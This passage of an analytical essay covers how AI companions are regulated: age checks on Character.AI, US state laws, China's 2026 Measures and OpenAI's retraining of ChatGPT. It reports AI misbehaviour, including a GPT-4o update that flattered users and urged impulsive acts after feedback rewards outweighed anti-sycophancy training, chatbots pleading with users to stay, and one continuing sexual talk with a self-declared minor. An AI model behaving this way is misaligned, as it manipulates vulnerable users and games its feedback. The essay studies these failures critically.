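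A year later, about 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts belonged to registered minors, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). That doesn't show that the limit failed, because minors may keep an account for Stories and some of the accounts may be dormant. The figure also excludes teenagers who registered as adults.

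The evidence of evasion is anecdotal. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, says that enforcement is weak and that it is easy to sign up with a false age. It cites the many TikTok videos in which young people share their characters and funny conversations as a sign that they still get in. Some of those videos could predate the ban.

Nobody seems to have tracked whether minors moved to other services either, though some probably did. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that when Soulmate, another companion app, shut down, many of its users tried to recreate their companion on a different platform. A teenager who did the same could end up on a service with fewer safeguards than the one that turned them away.

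*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. Some of these users accepted that younger people needed limits and wanted sexual material blocked, but objected to losing comfort and creative writing as well. One had used an app to cope with mental health problems and lost access because they were a minor. Others wanted alternatives and time to adjust.

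Do and colleagues looked for signs of distress on a larger scale. They listed 30 occasions when a company changed or withdrew an AI companion, including when Character.AI introduced its age limit. For 19 of them, they compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before with posts from the 14 days after, using three unrelated forums to account for general trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several rises were larger when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship.

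These results combine all the events, so they don't show how strongly people reacted to Character.AI's limit. They may also overstate the distress. Unless a change cut off access completely, Do and colleagues included it only if users had visibly objected. People who are upset also have more reason to post, so the posts on a forum can show more distress while the average user is fine. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether anyone was better off by the spring.

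The findings do suggest introducing a limit carefully. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Character.AI gave almost four weeks' notice and gradually shortened the sessions, which was probably kinder than closing the chats overnight.

### How a service works out someone's age

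Suppose the 16-year-old from the 2 a.m. conversation wants to get into a service for adults.

The simplest age check asks for a date of birth, and a teenager can pass it by entering an earlier year. An undated guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, describes this as Character.AI's only age check, though the guide was apparently written before the ban was complete.

The phone is a second source of information. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, the operating system collects the user's age when someone sets up the account. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer must request a signal, which puts the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. If a parent entered the right age, the developer learns that the user is 16 or 17, whatever age the teenager types. But the signal is only as accurate as the age entered at setup,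 and it may not be available if the teenager opens the chatbot in a web browser.

The provider can also predict age from behaviour. Character.AI built a model that classifies users by the kinds of characters they choose, combined with other data from the site and from third parties, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. Discord, a messaging service, uses signals such as how long an account has existed and which communities it belongs to. Koh (2026) explains in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors* that OpenAI also predicts age, and automatically gives a teen account to ChatGPT users its system detects as under 18. Most users don't have to do anything, and a false birth date alone doesn't determine the result. But the system needs behaviour to analyse, so a new user may have several conversations before it has much data.

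If the prediction is uncertain, the service can ask for a picture of the user's face and use software to estimate their age. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old look much alike, so a cautious service sets the threshold above 18, perhaps at 21, and asks anyone who looks younger for more proof. This stops more 16-year-olds but also inconveniences many 19-year-olds.

When other age checks fail, services usually ask for an identity document. Adults whom Character.AI mistook for minors could prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. A document shows an exact date of birth, but it also reveals a name and often an address. It can't show who is using the account later, so an older brother could pass the check and hand over the phone.

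Cryptographic age checks try to protect privacy. An organisation that already knows someone's date of birth issues them a digital credential, and the chatbot company learns only whether the holder is a minor. The 16-year-old would fail this check without revealing anything else.

### How many people a check gets wrong

Neither Character.AI nor OpenAI appears to have published error rates for its age prediction. Discord expects that more than 90% of its users won't have to confirm their age, but that figure doesn't measure how often its age predictions are right.

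Namvarpour and colleagues measured how well their classifier could identify teenagers' posts from text alone. In a test of 1,000 posts, it found 74% of those labelled as coming from teenagers. Its other published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the rest. Nobody checked the writers' real ages, so these rates measure only how well the classifier matched the labels.

Suppose a service of Character.AI's size had the same error rates. It has 20 million users, of whom 10% are minors.

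| | Total | Classed as minors | Classed as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 2 million | 1.48 million | 520,000 |
| Adults | 18 million | 290,000 | 17.71 million |

Over half a million minors would still have the adult version, and about 290,000 adults would have to prove their age or lose access. Roughly one in six people flagged would be an adult, compared with one in 20 in the Reddit test. The classifier is no worse here, but this service has nine adults for every minor, so even a low error rate among adults produces many mistakes.

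The provider can catch more minors by flagging people on weaker evidence, but this also flags more adults. If it missed only 10% of minors but wrongly flagged 10% of adults, it would let 200,000 minors through and flag 1.8 million adults, as many as the minors it correctly identified.

A real system might do better than this because it can draw on months of conversations, while the Reddit classifier had only a single post. But teenagers who want to keep an AI companion have much more reason to hide their age than teenagers posting on Reddit did.

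### What the laws require

California's first companion law gave minors extra protection only if the provider knew they were minors. Many other states' chatbot laws work similarly, though some also cover providers that have reason to know. A provider can reduce its duties under such a rule by not finding out whether its users are minors.

California closed this gap with SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, that a provider must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Apps will mostly rely on the age signal to establish users' ages. Where the signal can't establish a user's age, the provider will have to meet a standard that the state's attorney general is still finalising. The draft permits facial analysis, government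 identification and cryptographic methods, and rejects self-declared ages and age limits that exist only in the terms of service. Most of the new duties start in July 2027.

Colorado's 2026 law goes further in requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Its draft regulations accept largely the same methods as California's. New York's 2026 law bans certain companion features for minors. It also provides for several ways of checking age, including one without government identification, which matters to people who have no such document or don't want to hand one over.

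Australia's code, which offers a choice between an age check and a safer system, deals with restricted material. A chatbot that never produced such material might therefore need no age check, even if it pressed its users to keep talking to it every night.

US senators from both parties have proposed stricter rules. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect*, a report from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, describes two bills from 2025. The GUARD Act, led by the Republican Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. The CHAT Act, from the Republican Jon Husted, would let minors use them only if a parent or guardian registered the account. Neither appears to have become law. In another ITIF report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose was still warning in August 2026 of a patchwork of state rules,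 with nearly 100 state bills introduced.

### The argument over excluding teenagers

Part of the case for keeping minors out is that, as Fraser and colleagues point out, children and adolescents may be highly impressionable, and long exposure to artificial intimacy may impair their ability to form relationships. Several posts collected by Namvarpour and colleagues fit this concern. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot wasn't real. Another sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in real life or in a chat.

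Supporters of exclusion can also argue that the systems aren't good enough yet. One user in the same collection told a chatbot that they were underage, and it carried on with sexual language. A provider that can't reliably stop this has a weak case that its chatbot is ready for 14-year-olds. According to Hwb, Common Sense Media, whose survey found that most American teenagers had tried an AI companion, recommends that nobody under 18 use one.

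The experiments on attachment and loneliness covered so far recruited adults or university students, so they can't settle the question for teenagers. Nobody has shown that companions are safe for teenagers or that teenagers are better off without them. Much of the disagreement is about which side should have to prove its case. People who see a companion as a new product for children will want evidence of safety first, while people who see it as a kind of reading or conversation will want evidence of harm.

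ITIF argues that bans would take away benefits such as support at any hour, tutoring without embarrassment and a place to practise social skills. The posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied also include examples of these benefits. One user worked out their gender identity by trying different pronouns in a chat, and another said that practising romantic conversations had given them the confidence to tell their crush they liked him.

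ITIF also objects that the bills cover too much. It reads the CHAT Act as covering ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and even Siri, though their makers didn't design them as companions. A ban this broad would stop teenagers from using chatbots for homework help. If it covered only companion apps, they could still confide in ChatGPT. This is a good reason to change how general-purpose chatbots behave with minors instead of banning minors from using them.

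Newsom had faced a similar problem in October 2025, when he vetoed a California bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversations. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions could unintentionally ban minors from using the chatbots altogether. He had a point, because it is hard to show that a language model can't say something. Adam's Law, which he signed 11 months later, lets children use companion chatbots but regulates what they encounter there.

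### What age checks cost adults

A service that wants to keep out the one user in ten who is a minor has to check the adults too. ITIF objects that this can force adults to reveal their identity, which is a particular problem when people tell the product things they tell nobody else. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection quit a platform after it asked for a face check, because they feared hackers or being identified. A company can instead predict users' ages from their behaviour, but then it has to analyse what they do on the service.

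A company that goes bankrupt may try to sell such data. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, along with users' private conversations. Hong reports that the sale also covered IP addresses, location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised not to sell this information. The age limit had stopped minors from adding to their chats, but the company still had the old ones.

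The bankruptcy is poor evidence that a company can't afford to turn teenagers away. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI spent about 10 million dollars a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded 5.3 million. The company blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. Losing a tenth of its users can't have helped, but the company had always struggled to make a profit.

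### Whether an age limit makes the system better or worse

An age limit can remove the pressure on a provider to improve its chatbot. Once it has banned minors, the provider can tell regulators and parents that it has dealt with the problem, and leave the chatbot as clingy as before. Adults still use that version, as do any minors the age check missed.

Adam's Law may encourage this. Eichen and Leong explain that a provider that identifies and excludes minors only has to meet the age-check requirement and publish a description of how it does so. It avoids the risk assessments, independent audits and design rules that apply to providers that admit minors. For a small company, excluding minors could easily be cheaper.

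The same law also gives providers a reason to make their chatbots safer instead of shutting minors out. A company that wants teenage customers has to build something fit for them, and one that would rather not check ages has to give adults the same protections. OpenAI, which has far more to lose from excluding teenagers, has built a separate version for them. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that the company began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and tries to enrol young users automatically. The age check then decides which behaviour a user gets, so its mistakes do less damage, because an adult it misjudges gets a more cautious chatbot instead of losing access.

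That only helps if the teenage version is safer. In October 2026 a watchdog group found that some of its safeguards didn't work as intended and called the product an "unacceptable risk" to children, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

Australia's code rewards improvement more directly, since a medium-risk provider that makes its system safer can drop the age check. AB 1064 would have created a stronger incentive of the same kind, because a company could have offered its chatbot to teenagers only if the chatbot met a standard of behaviour. It is difficult to set a standard that a careful company can meet. If no model can meet it, the rule works as a ban and gives companies no more reason to improve their chatbots for teenagers than an outright ban would.

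Character.AI's age limit was the company's own decision, and the company is being sold. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) names the winning bidder as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. The attorneys general have argued that the platform can't change owners without the safeguards that state companion laws require. A new owner could reopen the chats to teenagers in states without such laws. In California, from July 2027, it would have to redesign them first.

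## China's 2026 rules: time reminders, bans for minors and limits on design

China's national rules combine most of the measures covered so far, including notices, age limits and parental controls, with direct limits on how a companion may behave. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and four other government bodies published the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

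Chinese officials were worried about emotional dependence, especially among the young. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people. As with the earlier surveys of young people, it is unclear whether the AI use or the withdrawal came first. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) notes that policy discussions in China also often cited the American lawsuit over a Florida teenager who killed himself after growing attached to a Character.AI chatbot.

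### What providers have to do

The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, has 32 articles. The main ones divide up like this:

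| Article | Duty | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Don't cater to users excessively, induce dependence or manipulate them into bad decisions | System-side |
| 10 | Don't make replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing addiction a goal of the service | System-side |
| 13 | Produce calming replies when a user shows extreme emotion | System-side |
| 13 | Contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger | Use-side |
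| 14 | Offer no virtual partners or relatives to minors; get parental consent for other companions for under-14s | Use-side |
| 14 | Provide a minor mode with time limits, reminders of reality and parental controls | Use-side |
| 18 | Tell users they are talking to an AI; remind them of the time every two hours | Use-side |
| 19 | Let users leave easily, and don't keep them talking | System-side |
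| 22, 25 | Assess safety and report to the regulator; app stores must check | Accountability |

The ban on virtual partners works as an age limit on one kind of character. A provider could also comply by having the same chatbot refuse to play a 15-year-old's boyfriend, which would be a system-side measure. Providers must offer time limits in the minor mode, but the Measures don't set a number of hours. Parents can also receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

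These rules would do more for the 16-year-old at 2 a.m. than the American laws of 2025. The chatbot couldn't play a girlfriend or boyfriend, although it could still play a friend without a parent's consent. A reminder would appear after two hours. Article 19 also requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave through a button, a voice command or a keyword, and bars the provider from hindering them by carrying on the conversation. It is unclear whether the teenager's message, "I should sleep", counts as asking to leave. If it does, the chatbot's clinging reply would break the rules, even if the user were an adult.

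### Who gets the two-hour reminder

Published summaries disagree about this. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of excessive dependence. *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), from Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in China, does too.

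The two-hour reminder, however, almost certainly applies to everyone, including adults who show no sign of a problem. In City-Yuwa's translation of the full text, one sentence of article 18 requires a pop-up telling users who show signs of dependence that an AI wrote what they are reading. The next sentence requires a reminder for every two hours of continuous use and doesn't mention dependence. Xinhua also lists the two duties separately. The December 2025 draft, Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), put them in different articles.

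The final version is milder than the draft, which would have required providers to remind users to pause. Providers now only have to remind users to watch the time. They can do this with a pop-up or in the conversation itself, where the reminder may be harder to ignore than a pop-up the user has closed many times. There is little evidence on how well either form works.

### Time limits on video games as a precedent

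China has gone much further with video games. Singer and Sheehan describe substantial restrictions on how long minors may play, and a minor mode that mobile internet providers must offer. They see the companion rules as China's first use of these anti-addiction tools on AI systems. But regulators left out the strictest tool, as the Measures set no compulsory time limit for anyone. Adults get a reminder, and teenagers also get any limit set in the minor mode.

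Even if the game limits had greatly reduced children's playing time, they would be only a rough guide to the effects of the new rules. They stop a child from playing, whereas a reminder leaves the decision to the user. They also apply only to minors, so they provide little evidence about adults. A compulsory limit on companions could cut off a conversation about suicide, a risk that a limit on games mostly doesn't carry. Users could also get round it more easily than a game limit, by switching to a general-purpose chatbot.

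Hours may be the wrong thing to limit in any case, as the experiment with a two-week break from AI suggested.

### From the draft to the final rules

Regulators changed a good deal between December and April:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, with listed exemptions |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other companions only under 14 |
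| Older users | No simulated relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| User says they will kill themselves | A human takes over the chat; provider contacts family | Provider intervenes and contacts family |
| Emergency contacts | Minors and older users | Users in general |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all of it | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| User who poses a serious safety risk | Provider restricts the user and reports to the authorities | No such duty; provider must deal with serious risks in the service |
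| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Most of the changes made the rules easier for companies to follow. Singer and Sheehan had expected regulators to soften the rule on training data, because almost all Chinese AI companies use conversations to improve their models and officials didn't want to hold them back. The rules on minors became stricter in one respect and looser in another. A 15-year-old can no longer have a virtual boyfriend even with a parent's consent, but no longer needs that consent for a virtual friend.

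Because the final text drops the rule on older users, a widow is allowed to talk to an AI imitation of her husband. This could comfort her or expose her to fraud, and the rules now rely on warnings to address that risk.

### How to tell when a companion is too agreeable

Article 8's phrase about catering to users excessively comes close to what AI researchers call sycophancy. Legal Daily's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) gives a good reason for regulating it. Each message can comply with the content rules while the messages together amount to emotional manipulation. A filter that checks one reply at a time would miss this, so a regulator has to look at how the company designed the service and what it is trying to achieve.

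It is much less clear how anyone would prove a violation. Article 8 lists excessive catering to users, dependence and damage to real relationships in a single clause, so a provider could argue that the regulator has to prove all three. Article 10 concerns a provider's goals, but few companies would write down that they want to replace their users' friends, and a chatbot can do so without anyone intending it.

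In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, a commentary written just before the rules took effect, Zhang (2026) asks how companies could implement the bans on dependence and excessive catering. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect in the British trial, so a test that caught only the warmest companions would not be enough. A regulator could still run standard conversations with each companion and score the replies, much as the British researchers did with commercial models. That would at least catch a chatbot that pleads with users to stay.

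Zhang also doubts that a rule for one type of service can work when general-purpose chatbots can cause dependence too. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) likewise criticise the definitions, and propose separate duties for companies that offer a companion directly and those that do so indirectly.

One way out is to define the service by how it behaves. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft Chinese technical standards. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of these three criteria:

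- The system is actively recognising the user's emotions.
- What it recognises affects its replies.
- It replies in a structured empathetic style.

This would cover a general-purpose chatbot whenever it acted as a companion, whatever its maker called it. But the first two criteria depend on emotion recognition. A provider that switched off emotion recognition could meet only the third criterion, so it would escape the rules however affectionate its chatbot was. It would also lose one way of noticing that a user was in danger.

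### Assessments, app stores and small fines

A provider has to assess its service's safety before launching it or adding companion features, and again when it reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers training data, crisis handling, complaints, users' ages and how long they spend on the service. The provider sends its report to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews these reports every year and can inspect the company. Officials therefore get some of the behavioural data that elsewhere only the provider has. The Measures don't require anyone to publish this data, so outside researchers may never see it.

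App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. So they also check small companies that a regulator might never notice.

The fines are low. Unless another law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about 1,500 to 15,000 dollars, according to Latham & Watkins). If the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. The highest fine equals only about two days of New York's maximum daily penalty. The regulator's power to stop new registrations or close the service is a greater threat to a large Chinese company. The Measures require a complaints procedure, but they don't give injured users a right to sue like the one in California's law.

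Chinese regulators were already acting against companion services before the new rules, mostly over sexual content. Sixth Tone reports that Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of one app, Zhumengdao, in June 2025 over suggestive content that harmed minors. By 26 June 2026, a campaign in the same city had led to the removal of more than 14,000 AI characters and tools, according to National Business Daily's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026). Its examples are gambling and software that undresses people in photos, so the figure is weak evidence of how regulators will treat emotional dependence. The Shanghai office had also briefed nearly 100 platforms on the new rules and pressed them to check minors' identities.

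### Three large chatbots close their characters

Shortly before the rules took effect, three of China's biggest AI apps dropped a feature that many people used for companionship. Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance told users of Doubao that its "agents" would close on 15 July. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that Alibaba's Qwen sent a similar notice the next day, giving human-like and user-created agents until 10 July.

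An agent in this sense is a version of the chatbot that the company or a user has set up with a fixed personality and tone. It could be a lover, a game character, a tutor or an assistant. Doubao and Qwen closed this feature within their general-purpose chatbots, removing tutors as well as boyfriends. Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, writes instead that the companies pulled their companion apps.

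The Measures didn't require the closures, since they don't forbid romantic companions for adults. Doubao's notice cited "product function adjustments", and Qwen's cited upgrades and maintenance, but the timing strongly suggests that the rules played a part. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma and Zhang (2026) presented the closures as compliance, though an analyst they interviewed thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a feature with limited commercial prospects.

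The number of agents may explain much of the decision. Doubao had more than eight million in May 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). To keep them, ByteDance would have had to find every agent that simulated a partner or relative and hide it from minors. Without them, Doubao can more easily claim the exemption for question answering and work assistants. ByteDance stayed in the companion business and directed users to Maoxiang, a separate app where they can create new characters.

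Keeping companions in a separate app should make it easier to check ages and assess safety. But Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, and some of them will keep talking to it about their loneliness even without a named character. If regulators treat Doubao as exempt, the rules won't cover these conversations.

Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by Xinhua, expected the Measures to push companies away from maximising engagement and towards building healthier companions. These three companies first responded by removing the feature, which is close to what California's governor had feared when he vetoed AB 1064.

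### What users lost, and where they went

Doubao gave its users 12 days' notice and let them save their conversations until 15 October. Qwen gave six days' notice for human-like agents and didn't let users access old chats afterwards. Article 20 requires advance notice where possible but sets no minimum period.

Many users were distressed. Stanciuc relays an Associated Press interview with Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Others deleted the apps in protest, or uploaded their old chats to another service to rebuild the character there. Several other chatbot apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began to require identity checks, so at least some users moved their AI companionship to services that know who they are.

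The loss differed greatly between two women whom Sixth Tone interviewed in September. One, a 24-year-old postgraduate, had talked to a video game character for more than five hours a day and credited him with pulling her out of self-doubt. The other had made a copy of her ex-boyfriend from recordings of his voice and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She felt addicted, and the chats made her cling to the past. She seems to be the kind of user the rules are meant to protect. Yet when the agent closed, she moved her data to Maoxiang, paid for another copy of him on a third platform, and said she would gladly pay to have the original agent back.

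Interviews with a few grieving users suggest that abruptly removing a companion doesn't necessarily end the dependence, but they can't show how most people reacted. Ma and Zhang found that opinion on social media was divided. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should help users save memories, move their characters and mourn.

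### Reading conversations to find dependence

A provider can measure how long someone chats without reading the conversations, but it can't tell from this whether the person is dependent. Both women might have chatted for similar hours, although one says the conversations helped her and the other says they trapped her. To tell them apart, the provider would have to analyse what they wrote about their insecurities and their exes.

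A sentence in the draft required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were. The final version omits it, but still requires providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence and to act when they discover dependence, extreme emotion or danger. A provider could try to discover as few of these problems as possible, but that would be risky because its safety assessment has to explain how it identifies users in a crisis.

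The Measures require providers to secure conversations with safeguards such as encryption, let users delete them, and get consent before sharing them with another company unless the law says otherwise. Parents see a summary of their child's use. These rules do not prevent the provider itself from analysing the conversations.

Users also have to name an emergency contact or guardian, whom the provider must call if the user is clearly about to harm themselves or is facing a serious financial loss. The call could save a life, but it could also tell a parent about the sexuality or abuse that a teenager had confided to a chatbot because they couldn't tell their family. Some people who know about the rule will probably keep their worst thoughts to themselves, which would make a crisis harder to detect.

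Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that the human takeover in the draft rules could make matters worse, because a stranger would suddenly appear in a conversation the user thought was private. Regulators dropped the takeover, but an unexpected call from a parent may feel similar to the user.

Identifying vulnerable users more accurately would probably require even more monitoring. Dong and Wang argue that the Measures' test of who is vulnerable is too simple and should also consider a person's mental condition. This makes sense, since a severely depressed 30-year-old may be in more danger than a contented 17-year-old. But someone would have to diagnose the depression, or software would have to infer it from the chats.

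### Political controls in the same rules

The article that forbids providers to induce dependence also forbids political content. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026) summarises the banned activities in a list that begins with content that endangers national security or incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and places emotional dependence fifth. Training data must also conform to "socialist core values".

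People tell an AI companion what they think about their government as well as about their partner. A provider that has to look for signs of distress and also keep forbidden politics out of the replies could easily use one monitoring system for both. The draft would have made this more dangerous by requiring providers to report risky users to the authorities. The final text omits that duty, which is a real improvement. But Latham & Watkins note that earlier rules on verifying users' real identities still apply, so users can't count on being anonymous.

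*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the draft with the first New York and California laws. In Xin's account, the American laws let adults decide how close they want to be to an AI and intervene only in emergencies such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and builds social values into the design. How acceptable this is depends on whose values they are. Few people would object to a rule against exploiting loneliness, but some Chinese users suspect that the government's real concern is the birth rate.

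Other countries could adopt some of the Measures without the surveillance or the politics. Article 19, for example, only requires a provider to stop when users ask to leave, which it can do without knowing their age, feelings or beliefs.

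## How OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour towards vulnerable users

China's rules forbid AI companions to cater to users excessively, but leave each company to work out how to train a chatbot that doesn't. OpenAI has been trying to do this with ChatGPT since April 2025, when an update made the chatbot so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Later that year, OpenAI retrained its default model to respond differently to people who seemed delusional, suicidal or emotionally dependent on ChatGPT.

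### The update that testers liked

The update changed GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and reached all users by 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem arose in reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

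Suppose, for example, that a user asks whether to quit their job to sell a gadget that nobody seems to want. A frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.4, and training pushes the model towards flattery. Several small changes that each look harmless could together have the same effect.

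OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Asking more users which version they preferred would probably not have helped, because people tend to prefer a flattering model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Kirk and colleagues see the same weakness in ratings of brief exchanges.

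By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day and required nothing from users. But a bad update reaches users just as fast as a good one, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a model whose personality seemed wrong, even if users liked it.

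### Retraining for psychosis, self-harm and dependence

Restoring the older GPT-4o didn't make ChatGPT safe for people in distress. In August 2025, on the day a family sued it over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones (*OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features*, THE Journal, 2025). People who come to depend on a chatbot, or who develop delusions while using it, tend to have long conversations.

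On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, by then ChatGPT's default model. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the process. Staff first wrote detailed guides to each type of sensitive conversation, describing good and bad replies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's own. The company then trained the model towards the replies it wanted and measured the results.

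In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The retrained model thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to the good things people give them, not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. For a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the desired reply takes the fear seriously but states clearly that no aircraft can do that.

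OpenAI also made changes outside the model. It expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take a break during long sessions, a measure aimed at how people use ChatGPT. It had also started moving some sensitive conversations to models it considered safer.

### How many people show signs of trouble

OpenAI published estimates of how common these conversations were:

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
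|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Both 0.15% figures count people active in a given week rather than messages. Someone who mentions suicide in one of 200 messages counts as a full user in the first measure but adds only one message to the second. The definitions for suicide also differ slightly between the two columns, since the user figure covers only explicit signs and the message figure includes implicit ones.

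ChatGPT has at least 500 million weekly users, so 0.15% is at least 750,000 people. The three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Because these cases are so rare, false alarms can make up much of the total. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary users, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of a 0.15% figure.

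The software can also miss people. It counts only what appears in conversations during one week, and someone who cancels plans with friends to talk to ChatGPT may never mention it. This may be one reason the figure for attachment is so much lower than the British trial's questionnaires would suggest.

### How much the replies improved

OpenAI measured the effect of the October update in three ways:

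| Area | Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Score on automated tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The figures for real use are the most relevant, but OpenAI gave them as relative reductions, without a starting rate. A fall of 80% could therefore mean that undesired replies went from 10% to 2% of these conversations, or from 1% to 0.2%.

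The automated scores show the biggest improvement but probably deserve the least weight. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models did the grading and that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The August model was therefore almost guaranteed a low score, and any model that made different mistakes would look better. *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a critical commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the jump from 27% to 92% looks like the result of training on the test, given how much smaller the other improvements were.

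The clinicians' ratings are more reassuring, because trained people judged more than 1,800 replies. But they used OpenAI's definition of a good reply, and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. They disagreed partly about what a distressed person should hear. For example, a psychiatrist might want a firm correction, while a family doctor might prefer to keep the person talking.

The update seems to have done little harm to the model's performance in other areas. The model's accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, and most of its other safety scores rose slightly.

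### Noticing danger that builds up slowly

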